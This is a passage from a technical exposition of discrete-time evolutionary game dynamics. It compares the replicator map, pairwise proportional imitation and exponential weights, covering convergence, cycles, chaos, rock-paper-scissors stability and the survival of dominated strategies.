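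The absence of overshooting is not peculiar to Hawk-Dove. Let a and b be the fitness of the first strategy against the first and second strategies, and let c and d be the fitness of the second strategy against the same opponents, all with the baseline included. Instead of the share x, consider the odds u = x/(1 − x), the number of users of the first strategy for each user of the second. Selection multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two fitnesses, so the next odds are

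u′ = u (au + b) / (cu + d)

The slope of this function of u is

(ac u² + 2ad u + bd) / (cu + d)²

which cannot be negative if a, b, c and d are all non-negative. A population that starts with more users of the first strategy therefore never has fewer of them a generation later than a population that starts with less. In particular, a population that starts below x* can reach x* but cannot pass it, because a population that starts exactly at x* stays there.

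Below a stable mixed equilibrium x*, the share also rises in every generation. Because it cannot pass x*, it must approach a limit. That limit has to be a rest point, and x* is the only one possible. By the same reasoning, a share that starts above x* falls toward it. In the Stag Hunt, where the mixed equilibrium is unstable, populations on either side of it move away and end up with only one strategy. The same happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the population contains only tit-for-tat and always-defect.

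The replicator equation moves the population in the same direction and cannot carry it across a rest point either. So for two strategies, the choice between the two rules affects how long the population takes but not where it ends up. This also holds if an algorithm replaces only a fraction of its members at a time, because the next share, a weighted average of the old share and F(x), still increases with x.

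Hofbauer states that with two strategies the map is strictly increasing, so populations converge to rest points. This also follows from a more general result. Losert and Akin (1983), in *Dynamics of Games and Genes*, proved that the replicator map is one-to-one for any number of strategies, which means that two different populations never become identical in the next generation. With two strategies, the map leaves 0 and 1 fixed, and a continuous one-to-one map of the interval that fixes both endpoints must be increasing.

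The condition applies to every entry in the payoff matrix, so positive fitnesses in the population do not guarantee convergence. Suppose a modeller gives each Hawk and Dove its average payoff as fitness and adds no baseline. Near the equilibrium both types earn about 6.25, so roulette-wheel selection works. But the slope there is 1 − 14.58/6.25 = −1.33, and a population that starts with 60 per cent Hawks ends up alternating between about 48 and 62 per cent. No fitness becomes negative, but the proof does not apply because the matrix contains the −25 that a Hawk earns against another Hawk. A baseline C of 25 or more rules out such a cycle.

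### Three processes with long steps

The previous section introduced three step-by-step processes that share the replicator equation as their limit: the replicator map with C = 1/δ, pairwise proportional imitation and exponential weights. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare what happens to them when the step δ is long. Their article, which appeared in the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 2025, uses an anti-coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the partner chooses:

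| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | γ_A |
| B | γ_B | 0 |

The gains γ_A and γ_B are positive, and at equilibrium a share p = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B) of the population plays A. Adding 25 to both payoffs against a Hawk and subtracting 15 from both payoffs against a Dove puts Hawk-Dove in this form, with gains of 35 for Hawks and 25 for Doves. These changes preserve the payoff differences between the two strategies, so they affect only the step length of the replicator map.

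In this game L = γ_Aγ_B/(γ_A + γ_B), which is also the average payoff at equilibrium. The slope at the equilibrium is 1/(1 + δL) for the replicator map and 1 − δL for both of the other processes. For Hawk-Dove in this form, the slopes are:

| Step δ | Replicator map, C = 1/δ | Imitation and exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.46 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | −1.33 |

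At δ = 0.16, the replicator map converges faster than it does with shorter steps. Under imitation, the share of Hawks instead ends up alternating between about 45 and 76 per cent, and under exponential weights it ends up alternating between 30 and 87 per cent.

The replicator map is stable because it divides by average fitness. Increasing δ reduces C, but the time step, 1/(C + π̄), is always shorter than 1/π̄. At the equilibrium of this game, π̄ equals L, so the step is too short to overshoot. At the extreme, C = 0, a single generation takes any mixed population to the equilibrium. The other two processes do not divide by average fitness, so nothing shortens their steps.

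Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove the following.

**Replicator map.** Every population that contains both strategies converges to the equilibrium, whatever the value of δ.

**Pairwise proportional imitation.** Every mixed population converges if δ is at most 2/L. Above that value, the equilibrium repels nearby populations. However, δ cannot exceed an upper limit without pushing shares outside the range from 0 to 1. If one gain is more than twice the other, the equilibrium is still stable at that limit, so the population converges for every permitted δ. If the gains are closer together, then for δ between 2/L and the limit the population converges only from a countable set of starting points. If the gains are within about 25 per cent of each other, the process becomes chaotic before δ reaches the limit.

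**Exponential weights.** The process again converges for δ up to 2/L, but here δ has no upper limit. If the gains are unequal, the process becomes chaotic once δ is large enough. Equal gains never produce chaos, and when δ is large almost every population ends up alternating between two states, σ and 1 − σ.

In Hawk-Dove, where one gain is 1.4 times the other, 2/L is 0.137 and the limit for imitation is 0.196. Imitation can therefore produce cycles, but the theorem's result on chaos does not cover this game.

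The published thresholds need some care. The proofs assume that the two gains sum to 1, which gives a threshold of 2/(γ_Aγ_B). For gains of any size, the threshold is

δ = 2(γ_A + γ_B)/(γ_Aγ_B)

Using the shorter formula for Hawk-Dove without rescaling the gains would give a value sixty times too small. The caption to the article's diagram of cycles for p = 0.45 also contains an error. It puts the first loss of stability at 22/9, or about 2.4, which is 2 divided by 0.45 and then multiplied by 0.55. The formula in the theorem divides 2 by both numbers, which gives about 8.08.

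In the same diagram, cycles longer than two steps appear at much smaller values of δ with imitation than with exponential weights. With imitation, a longer cycle replaces the two-step cycle at a δ of about 10.5, and a three-step cycle appears at 12.5, just below the limit of 13.2. With exponential weights, these changes occur at about 25 and 55.5.

### What chaos means here

The theorem uses Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition of chaos. A map is Li-Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting states such that any two populations starting from different states in the set keep coming arbitrarily close together and keep moving apart by more than some fixed distance. Knowing the state of such a population approximately is therefore not enough to predict its state in the distant future.

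The proof for exponential weights uses the logarithm of the odds, which changes by −δ(γ_A + γ_B)(x − p) in each step. After three steps, the share of A is therefore lower than at the start exactly when the shares before each step average more than p. Suppose p is below 1/2 and the starting share is positive and between 3p − 1 and p. A very long step carries the share almost to 1, so the first two shares add up to more than 3p. The share is then above its starting value after one step and below it after three. By a theorem of Li, Misiurewicz, Pianigiani and Yorke, a continuous map of an interval with such a starting point has a cycle of three steps, which implies cycles of every other length and Li-Yorke chaos. If p is above 1/2, the same argument works with A and B swapped. If p is exactly 1/2, then 3p − 1 equals p and no starting share lies between them, which is why equal gains are the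 exception.

The same contrast between the two kinds of multiplicative weights appears in other games. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study games in which a choice becomes worse as more players make it. They show that the linear version, which has the same form as the replicator map, converges in all such games, even if every player learns at a different rate. The exponential version can fail to converge even with only two players and two options.

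A map can be Li-Yorke chaotic even when the chaotic set is so small that a randomly chosen start almost never belongs to it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) show in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* that this happens for exponential weights with two strategies. If p is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and the step is long enough, a cycle of n steps attracts almost every start. In Hawk-Dove, where p = 7/12, a very long step therefore leads almost every population into a cycle of 12 steps, even though the map is Li-Yorke chaotic.

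At another step length, with p = 0.3868 and δ(γ_A + γ_B) = 26, Bielawski and colleagues find two separate cycles, one of four steps and one of six, and a population's starting shares determine which one it settles into. Their numerical results also suggest that at some parameter values typical populations wander over whole ranges of shares without ever repeating, which is much closer to what most people mean by chaos.

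Even then, the long-run average of the shares is predictable. The logarithm of the odds stays within bounds, because it falls when nearly everyone plays A and rises when nearly everyone plays B. Its changes must therefore average zero in the long run, which requires x to average p. In the Hawk-Dove cycle between 30 and 87 per cent, the average is 7/12. The cycle between 45 and 76 per cent under imitation has a slightly higher average, about 61 per cent.

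Even when the average shares of the strategies over a cycle match the equilibrium, the average payoff need not. With the original Hawk-Dove payoffs, the population earns 15.6 on average when 30 per cent are Hawks and −12.7 when 87 per cent are. Over the cycle it averages about 1.4, compared with 6.25 at the equilibrium. An experimenter who records only the average shares would miss this large loss.

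### Which "discrete replicator equation"?

Two different maps are called "the discrete replicator equation", which explains why several physicists have reported chaos in it for games with two strategies, despite the convergence result above.

Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, use

x_i′ = x_i + x_i (π_i − π̄)

This is the constant-step formula of pairwise proportional imitation, with δ = 1, so their results do not describe fitness-proportional selection. They give cooperators 1 against each other and S against defectors, and defectors T against cooperators and 0 against each other. They vary S and T and calculate the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical populations drift apart; a positive value indicates chaos.

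They find both cycles and chaos, but not in the range that most studies cover, with T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1. The slope test explains why. In the anti-coordination games, where S > 0 and T > 1, the gains are S and T − 1, and the slope at the equilibrium is

1 − S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1)

Neither gain exceeds 1 in the usual range, so the slope is at least 0.5. When S = T, the equilibrium becomes unstable only if S and T exceed about 4.56.

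Some of the chaos that Vilone and colleagues report also could not occur in any population, because shares become negative or exceed 1. They call these solutions unphysical but consider them informative, since tiny differences at the start can determine which boundary a share crosses first. Under fitness-proportional selection with non-negative payoffs, shares always stay between 0 and 1 because each is a strategy's fraction of the population's total fitness.

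Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2018) study both maps in *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator dynamics*, calling the constant-step map type I and the fitness-proportional map type II. They consider only payoffs that keep every share between 0 and 1. They prove that type II never produces cycles or chaos by showing that the map is nondecreasing. Type I produces both, but chaos occurs only in a small region of S and T. They trace the route to chaos along the line T = 1 + S, where the two gains are equal and p = 1/2. This agrees with the later theorem that chaos under imitation occurs when the gains are close to each other.

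Pandit and colleagues find no realisable chaos in Chicken, which appears to contradict Vilone and colleagues, who found it in the Snowdrift game, another name for Chicken or Hawk-Dove. Much of the disagreement comes from the labels. Vilone and colleagues call every game with S > 0 and T > 1 Snowdrift, whereas Pandit and colleagues call only those with S < 1 Chicken and the rest Leader or Battle of the Sexes. When S < 1, the slope above is always positive, so the equilibrium is stable and the chaos must occur in the other games.

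Whether the generations settle down depends on the size of the payoffs as well as the type of game, because multiplying all the payoffs has the same effect on the constant-step map as lengthening the step. Dawkins's Hawk-Dove payoffs, rescaled to this form, have S = 0.625 and T = 1.875, well inside the usual range. Multiplying these rescaled payoffs by more than about 5.5 makes the equilibrium unstable, although its position and the order of the payoffs stay the same. Pandit and colleagues call this multiplier the weight of fitness deviation and show that a large enough weight can produce chaos in Chicken too.

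They firmly reject the idea that type II's better behavior makes it the better model. Their main argument is that a scientist cannot choose the payoffs found in nature, and that type II gives impossible shares if some payoffs are negative, as in their versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. But a baseline solves that problem, and their analysis shows that a larger baseline makes more games admissible. Their better argument is that type II makes a given payoff advantage count for less when the population is doing well. This is a substantive assumption about reproduction, and it need not hold for people who imitate one another.

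Names are an unreliable guide in later work too. *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* (Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) uses the constant-step formula, although it describes its "replicator map" as a model of Darwinian selection in generations that do not overlap, which suggests the roulette wheel. As the slope test predicts, the equilibrium gives way to a two-step cycle when S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1) reaches 2. Readers can tell the two maps apart by checking whether the formula divides by average fitness.

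It is less clear whether any real population takes steps long enough for chaos. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty derive the constant-step map from Wright–Fisher sampling, dividing each payoff difference by the largest one possible to keep every probability of becoming a parent between 0 and 1. They prove that this map has no cycles or chaos with two strategies and a single population. In an anti-coordination game, the division limits δ to 1 divided by the larger gain, so the slope at the equilibrium is at least 0.5. Instability would require a step at least four times this limit, or 4.8 times in Hawk-Dove.

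Supporters of the longer steps are thinking more of learning than of reproduction. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos mention people who revise their choices quickly, and a long step could roughly represent several rounds of comparison based on the same out-of-date payoffs. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, extend the result to anti-coordination games with any payoffs. For each such game they construct rules that become chaotic when δ is large enough, including rules that let people adopt strategies nobody currently uses. They acknowledge that these constructions can look artificial, but show that a slightly modified form of pairwise proportional imitation also becomes chaotic. For reproduction, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty consider it an open problem to find a process of births and deaths that leads to the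 constant-step map, including its chaos.

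## What changes when there are three or more strategies?

With three or more strategies, the replicator equation and fitness-proportional selection can lead the same population to different outcomes. A population may converge to a mixed state under one rule and move away from it under the other. A strategy that dies out under the replicator equation may take over under fitness-proportional selection. Both differences arise because three strategies can keep overtaking one another, whereas the shares of two strategies settle down and their payoffs stop changing. When the overtaking continues, payoffs keep varying, and the two rules average varying payoffs differently.

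Losert and Akin proved that the map is still one-to-one, but this no longer rules out cycles, because a one-to-one map of a triangle can rotate it.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Under the replicator map, growth factors multiply across generations, so one strategy gains on another in the long run if its fitness has the higher geometric mean (the T-th root of the product of its fitness values over T generations). Under the replicator equation, the strategy with the higher arithmetic mean payoff gains.

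The geometric mean of varying numbers is always below their arithmetic mean. If a strategy's fitness has mean m and a fairly small variance v, its geometric mean is approximately

m − v/(2m)

A strategy that earns 1 and 4 in alternate generations averages 2.5. With C = 0, the geometric mean of its fitness is 2, which is 0.5 below the arithmetic mean. With C = 10, its fitness alternates between 11 and 14, and the geometric mean is 12.41, only 0.09 below the arithmetic mean of 12.5. Increasing the baseline C raises m but leaves v unchanged, so variation matters less.

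### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock. Suppose that a tie pays a, a loss b and a win c, where c > a > b ≥ 0:

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | a | b | c |
| Paper | c | a | b |
| Scissors | b | c | a |

The only Nash equilibrium is the equal mix, with a third of the population playing each strategy. Hofbauer gives the conditions under which every population that contains all three strategies converges to it:

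- **Replicator equation:** 2a < b + c
- **Replicator map with C = 0:** a² < bc

The first condition requires the payoff for a tie to be less than the arithmetic mean of the payoffs for a win and a loss. The second is harder to satisfy because the payoff for a tie must be less than their geometric mean.

The reason is clearest when nearly everyone plays Rock. The average fitness is then close to a, while Paper has fitness c and Scissors has fitness b. In one generation, Rock's share hardly changes, Paper's grows to about c/a times its previous size, and Scissors' shrinks to about b/a times its previous size. The product of the three shares is therefore multiplied by about bc/a². This product is zero if any strategy is missing and largest at the equal mix. If bc is less than a², the product shrinks near every corner of the triangle of possible states. Under the replicator equation, the product's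 growth rate near a corner is about (c − a) + (b − a), which is positive when b + c exceeds 2a.

To cover the other states, Hofbauer uses Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that only ever move in one direction as the population changes. For the replicator equation, the product x₁x₂x₃ itself works. Its relative growth rate is

((b + c)/2 − a)(3(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − 1)

The second bracket is zero at the equal mix and positive everywhere else, so the sign of the first bracket determines whether the product rises or falls.

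For the map, the product has to be divided by average fitness, which gives V = x₁x₂x₃/f̄. From one generation to the next, V changes by a factor of

f₁f₂f₃ / (f̄² f̄′)

where f̄′ is the average fitness in the next generation. Multiplying this out shows that the numerator minus the denominator equals bc − a² times a quantity that is positive for every mixture of all three strategies except the equal mix. So V rises in every generation if bc > a², and the population converges. If bc < a², V falls and the population moves towards the edges of the triangle. If bc = a², V stays constant and the population circulates on a closed curve.

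### An ESS that repels the population

Suppose a tie scores 2, a loss 0 and a win 5. Since 2a = 4 is less than b + c = 5, the equal mix is an ESS and attracts every mixed population under the replicator equation. But a² = 4 is greater than bc = 0, so the population moves away from the equal mix under the map with C = 0.

Suppose the population starts with 40 per cent Rock and 30 per cent each of Paper and Scissors. Paper has the highest fitness, so it spreads first. Scissors then spreads at Paper's expense, and then Rock recovers. Rock's share peaks at 56 per cent in generation 11 and at 94 per cent in generation 24, when fewer than 1 per cent of the population play Scissors.

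A baseline changes the condition for convergence to (a + C)² < (b + C)(c + C). The C² terms cancel, which leaves

C > (a² − bc)/(b + c − 2a)

In this example the threshold is 4/1 = 4. The next table shows how a small deviation from the equal mix changes on average, per generation and per unit of time in the replicator equation.

| Baseline C | Change per generation | Change per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
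| 0 | +11.6% | +29% |
| 1 | +4.4% | +15% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.7% | −8% |
| 100 | −0.15% | −14.5% |
| Replicator equation | – | −15.4% |

If the baseline is slightly above the threshold, the dynamics converge, but very slowly. With C = 10, a deviation takes about 105 generations to halve.

The threshold can be much higher in other games. If a win paid 4.1 instead of 5, the equal mix would still be an ESS, but C would have to exceed 40 for it to be stable. A modeller can also make the equal mix unstable in any game of this form by choosing C so that a loss gives a fitness of zero, because the right-hand side of the condition is then zero and the left-hand side is positive. This illustrates a finding in *Evolutionary Stability and Dynamic Stability in a Class of Evolutionary Normal Form* (Weissing, 1991) that rescaling the payoffs can stabilise or destabilise any ESS of a rock-paper-scissors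 game in discrete time. Such rescaling does not change whether a state is an ESS, so the ESS test alone does not determine whether the state is stable under the map.

### Why straight steps lead outwards

With three strategies, the replicator equation can rotate a small deviation from a rest point as well as shrink or enlarge it, so the stability test from the previous section has to account for rotation. The real part of a complex number λ, called an eigenvalue, gives the deviation's rate of growth or decline, and the imaginary part gives its speed of rotation. A step of length h multiplies the deviation by 1 + hλ, so the deviation shrinks if the absolute value |1 + hλ| is less than 1.

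For rock-paper-scissors, the eigenvalues at the equal mix are

λ = (1/3)[a − (b + c)/2 ± i(√3/2)(c − b)]

In the example, the eigenvalues λ are −1/6 ± 1.44i, so the population rotates much faster than it approaches the equilibrium. With C = 0, the average fitness at the equal mix is 7/3 and the step h is 3/7 of a unit of time. This gives 1 + hλ = 0.929 ± 0.619i, which has an absolute value of 1.116. With C = 4, the absolute value is exactly 1.

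When a population circles an equilibrium, generational updates tend to push it outwards. Its direction should change continuously, but each generation moves it in a straight line along the tangent, which leaves it slightly further from the equilibrium. Shorter steps reduce this drift, and a population that spirals inwards fast enough can overcome it.

If the population does not spiral inwards at all, no baseline is large enough. This happens in the zero-sum case, where 2a = b + c and a win gains exactly as much as a loss costs. Under the replicator equation, x₁x₂x₃ is then constant, so the population follows a closed orbit forever. For the map, however,

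(a + C)² − (b + C)(c + C) = (c − b)²/4

The right-hand side is positive and does not contain C, so the closed orbits become outward spirals for every C. The eigenvalues give the same result, because λ is purely imaginary and so |1 + hλ| exceeds 1 for every positive h.

A larger baseline slows the spiral. With payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 and C = 10, one trip around the equal mix takes about 109 generations and increases the distance from it by about 20 per cent. With C = 100, a trip takes about 1,090 generations and increases the distance by 1.8 per cent, so a simulation of a few cycles could easily look like a closed orbit. A large enough C keeps the continuous approximation accurate for any chosen length of time, but the approximation eventually fails if C is fixed and the process keeps running.

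### When an ESS does attract

A Lyapunov function explains Hofbauer's theorem that a large enough C makes an ESS asymptotically stable under the map. Let x̂ be an ESS in which every strategy is present, and let

V = Σ x̂_i ln x_i

which is largest at x̂. Under the replicator equation, V grows at the rate Σ x̂_i π_i − π̄. This is the payoff advantage of the ESS mix over the current population, and the definition of an ESS makes it positive near x̂. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the converse as well: a state is an ESS exactly when this function rises along all nearby paths.

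Under the map, with a step of length h = 1/(C + π̄), the change in V per generation is approximately

h (Σ x̂_i π_i − π̄) − ½h² Σ x̂_i (π_i − π̄)²

The first term is the gain from the replicator equation and the second is the loss from variation. Both are proportional to the squared distance from x̂, but the first scales with h and the second with h², so the first is larger when h is small. In the example with payoffs of 2, 0 and 5, the two terms are h/2 and 19h²/6 times the squared distance. They are equal when h = 3/19, which corresponds to C = 4.

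The theorem has a global version for games in which the equilibrium mix beats every other state. If C is large enough, every population that contains all the strategies converges to the equilibrium.

Being an ESS is sufficient but not necessary for stability in continuous time. In rock-paper-scissors games with unequal stakes, each strategy has its own gain from a win and its own loss from a defeat, both measured relative to a tie. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that the equilibrium attracts every mixed population if the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses. Weissing shows that an ESS also requires the stakes to be fairly similar, so some equilibria attract the population without being an ESS.

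The two rules also allow different kinds of motion. With three strategies, the replicator equation has no limit cycles, which are isolated closed orbits. Any closed orbits it has fill a whole region, as in the zero-sum game. Weissing found both stable and unstable limit cycles in the discrete version. These cannot occur with the equal stakes used above, because V then always rises, always falls or always stays constant.

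### Averages that never settle

A population that spirals outwards does not settle on one strategy. It spends a long time near all-Rock, switches quickly to nearly all-Paper, then to nearly all-Scissors, and so on. Each stay lasts longer than the one before. While Rock is common, the share of Scissors shrinks by a factor of b/a per generation. When Paper takes over, Scissors has to recover from that low level, growing by a factor of c/a per generation. With the baseline included in a, b and c, the length of each stay is therefore about

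ln(a/b) / ln(c/a)

times the length of the previous one. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when a² > bc. With zero-sum payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 and C = 10, the fitnesses are 9, 10 and 11, and each stay is about 10.5 per cent longer than the last.

Each stay is longer than the last by about the same factor, so the latest one always makes up about the same fraction of the population's history. The running average of Rock's share therefore does not converge either. In this example it eventually swings between about 30 and 37 per cent, and each swing takes longer than the last. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, Rock's average share over a closed orbit is exactly one third.

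In the special case C = 1, the zero-sum fitnesses are 0, 1 and 2, which gives a map that Menzel, Stein and Ulam studied in 1955. Every mixed population except the equal mix moves towards the edges. Hofbauer reports that Vallander asked in 1972 which edge states such a population keeps approaching. Barański and Misiurewicz answered in 2009 that populations from typical starts keep approaching every state on the edges, although starts with other long-run behaviour lie arbitrarily close to any state.

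The average can also be averaged again, which smooths most oscillations. Saburov (2022), in *Stable and Historic Behavior in Replicator Equations Generated by Similar-Order Preserving Mappings*, studies a class of zero-sum games in which the stake in each contest is higher when the winning strategy is more common. He proves that from any mixed start other than the rest point, the average of the shares, the average of those averages, and all further repeated averages fail to converge. Saburov uses the constant-step formula, but the result also applies to fitness-proportional selection. The average payoff in a zero-sum game is zero, so average fitness is always C, and the two maps are the same when the step is 1/C.

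### Two populations chasing each other

Cycles need only two strategies if there are two populations. Suppose each member of one population plays an opponent from the other, and both choose heads or tails. Members of the first population earn 1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and members of the second earn the reverse. If most of the first population choose heads, tails spreads in the second, which then makes tails spread in the first, and so on. Hofbauer shows that under the replicator equation the two populations follow closed orbits around the equilibrium, where half of each choose heads.

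The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are ±i, so the argument from zero-sum rock-paper-scissors applies here too. Under the replicator map, the pair of shares moves away from the equilibrium for every C, towards the edges of the square of possible states. With C = 10, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 37 per cent per cycle. Dividing by average fitness made the map stable in two-strategy games with one population, but here both the constant-step formula and the replicator map produce outward spirals.

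In another form of imitation that Hofbauer describes, each person observes at least two others and is more likely to adopt a strategy that earned more. The continuous version converges to the equilibrium, but so slowly near it that even short discrete steps overcome the attraction. The populations end up circling the equilibrium on a loop whose radius is proportional to √h, where h is the step length. Shorter steps bring the loop closer to the equilibrium, so here the continuous prediction is approximately right even in the long run.

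### Strategies that should die out

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some fixed mixture of strategies, earns more against every possible set of opponents. A rational player would never use it. Under the replicator equation, every strictly dominated strategy dies out if all strategies are present at the start.

To prove this, suppose that a mixture with weights p_i dominates strategy d. Viossat follows the quantity

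w = Σ p_i ln x_i − ln x_d

which grows at the rate Σ p_i π_i − π_d. Dominance means that this rate always exceeds some positive number, so w grows without limit. The sum Σ p_i ln x_i can never be positive, because no share exceeds 1. Therefore ln x_d must fall without limit, and strategy d dies out.

Under the map, w changes in each generation by

Σ p_i ln(C + π_i) − ln(C + π_d)

If a single strategy dominates d, this is still positive, and d dies out whatever the value of C. For example, cooperators disappear under both rules in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. But if only a mixture dominates d, the mixture's geometric mean fitness may be lower than d's even though its arithmetic mean payoff is higher.

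Here is a numerical version of Viossat's construction. The opponents come from a separate population that alternates between two moves. Strategies X and Y each do well against one of the moves, and a third strategy earns the same against both:

| | Odd generations | Even generations | Growth over two generations, C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Steady | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.84 |

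An equal mixture of X and Y earns 2.5 in every generation, so it strictly dominates Steady. Yet Steady's share grows by 21 per cent relative to the shares of both X and Y every two generations. If all three start with equal shares, Steady makes up 77 per cent of the population after 20 generations and 98 per cent after 50.

With a baseline of C, we compare (1 + C)(4 + C) with (2.2 + C)². The first is larger when 0.6C > 0.84, so X and Y survive and Steady dies out only if C exceeds 1.4. Under the replicator equation, Steady always dies out if the opponents' moves all last equally long.

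*Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2015) compares this with attitudes to risk. A cautious investor may prefer a safe return to a risky one with a higher average. The map similarly penalizes variable payoffs because it uses the logarithm of fitness. Overlapping generations reduce the effect. In the earlier overlap model, with no background births and opponents still switching at every step, Steady dies out if τ is below about 0.42.

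The opponents' alternation in this example comes from outside the population. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, had already found a game in which the population itself produces the variation. They add a fourth strategy, D, to a rock-paper-scissors game in which a tie is worth 1, a loss 0 and a win 2.35. D earns 1.1 against each of the other three. An equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors earns about 1.117 against each of them, and it also earns more against D than D does. The mixture therefore strictly dominates D, so in every population at least one of the other three strategies earns more than D.

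D survives under the map with C = 0 because the other three strategies cycle. Without D, they spiral towards the edges, since a² = 1 exceeds bc = 0. Near the edges, the average payoff lies between 1 and 1.09, so D's 1.1 is above average and its share grows. One strategy earns more than D there, but too few members use it to raise the average much. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that D dies out only if Rock, Paper and Scissors start with exactly equal shares. They set the payoff for a win at 2.35 because it has to exceed 2.3 for D to be dominated, and their proof is simplest if it is below 2.4.

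In the same game, D dies out under the replicator equation, and also under the map if the baseline C is high enough. When nearly everyone plays Rock, the geometric mean fitness of the other three strategies exceeds D's only if C is above about 26.6. This threshold is much higher than the 1.4 in the previous example because the mixture's advantage over D is so small.

Cabrales and Sobel (1992), in *On the limit points of discrete selection dynamics*, reconciled Dekel and Scotchmer's result with the earlier one for continuous time. As Viossat explains, they recognised that the logarithm of fitness replaces payoff in the proof. The argument works again if C is large enough for the game. It also works if C grows without limit over the generations, as long as the steps do not shrink so fast that the population stops moving before selection finishes.

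The outcome also depends on whether individuals can inherit mixtures of strategies. In the examples so far, each individual always uses the same strategy, so only the population as a whole can be mixed. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that dominated strategies disappear under the map if individuals can inherit mixtures and all mixtures are present at the start. In the numerical example, an individual that chooses between X and Y at random in every encounter averages 2.5 in each generation. Payoffs within a generation are averaged arithmetically, so variation between encounters doesn't slow this individual's growth, and its descendants outgrow Steady.

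More sophisticated players do not necessarily have the same effect. Dekel and Scotchmer also consider players who choose the best reply to the previous generation's population. In their example, these players fail to drive out a dominated strategy, even when the time between generations is very short, because their information is always slightly out of date.

### Cycles as evolutionary outcomes

Biologists have observed lasting cycles in the frequencies of throat colours in side-blotched lizards and of competing strains of *E. coli*. Weissing points out that competing strains of yeast in selection experiments also show the circular pattern of rock-paper-scissors. An ESS is a single state, so it cannot describe a lasting cycle, and several authors have recently looked for an equivalent concept that can.

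Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose an oscillatory ESS for continuous time in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*. The definition compares a cycle of period τ with a nearby path, whose state is averaged at each moment over the preceding time τ. The cycle is an oscillatory ESS if, over a full period, its states earn more against these averages than the nearby path's states do. If the cycle shrinks to a single state, the definition becomes that of an ordinary ESS. Limit cycles under the replicator equation need at least four strategies, so the concept does not apply to rock-paper-scissors.

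Chakraborty and colleagues argue that every oscillatory ESS is a stable limit cycle. If such a cycle includes all the strategies, the game can have no ordinary ESS and no other oscillatory ESS. They also give a four-strategy game with a stable limit cycle that is not an oscillatory ESS by their definition, so the converse is false. Their proof of stability needs some care because it treats each point on the cycle as an asymptotically stable rest point when the population is sampled once per period. A population pushed forward along the cycle can at most return to the cycle, not to its original timing.

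In *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games*, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021) study a different rule, in discrete time, and look for a game-theoretic counterpart to chaos with two strategies. They weight each payoff by 2x(1 − x), the probability that two randomly chosen members of the population use different strategies. They use these weighted payoffs to define a type of orbit and prove that any such orbit is either an unstable cycle or chaotic, though not every chaotic orbit meets the definition.

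They use the constant-step formula, so fitness-proportional selection does not produce these orbits. In one of their examples, the first strategy earns 1 against itself and 5.34 against the second, and the second earns 7.5 against the first and 0 against itself. The game has an ESS with about 45 per cent of the population using the first strategy, but populations that start near it behave chaotically. All four payoffs are non-negative, so under the replicator map every mixed population would converge to that ESS, even with C = 0.

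### Potential games

In some games, no cycle is possible under either rule, however many strategies there are. If the payoff matrix is symmetric, so that a_ij = a_ji, both players in a match always receive the same payoff. This is the basic kind of potential game, a game in which a single quantity rises whenever selection changes the population. Here that quantity is the average payoff. Under the replicator equation, it grows at a rate equal to twice the variance of payoffs across the population:

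dπ̄/dt = 2 Σ x_i (π_i − π̄)²

It therefore keeps rising until all the strategies in use earn the same.

The map has the same property, but this is harder to prove because a long step could in principle overshoot the maximum. Population geneticists proved around 1960 that average fitness rises in every generation unless the population is at a rest point. In their model, the strategies are variants of a gene, and a_ij is the probability that an individual with variants i and j survives. The matrix is symmetric because survival doesn't depend on which parent each variant came from.

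Suppose two partners receive 3 each if one plays A and the other B, 2 each if only one plays C, and nothing if both play the same strategy. A population starts with 80 per cent A and 10 per cent each of B and C. With no baseline, the average payoff is 0.84 at the start, 1.56 after one generation and 1.596 after two. It approaches its maximum of 1.6 as the population approaches 40 per cent A, 40 per cent B and 20 per cent C.

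Losert and Akin proved that with a symmetric matrix, every population converges to a single rest point in both discrete and continuous time. A rising average alone rules out cycles, but not endless drift along a connected set of rest points with the same average. Adding a baseline C keeps the matrix symmetric, so the result holds for every C that leaves no entry negative.

When there are several rest points, the starting shares still determine which one the population reaches, and the two rules can lead to different ones from the same start. Not every rule with the same continuous limit converges. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found chaos under imitation and exponential weights in a two-strategy game that is also a potential game, since adding a constant to one column makes its matrix symmetric.

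## What does chance do in a finite population?

Chance makes the shares of strategies in a finite population fluctuate around the path the deterministic rules predict. It can also wipe out a successful strategy while few members use it, and if no new variants appear, it eventually leaves the population with only one strategy. Reaching that point can take a hundred generations or a billion, depending on the population size N and the baseline fitness C.

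### The spread after one generation

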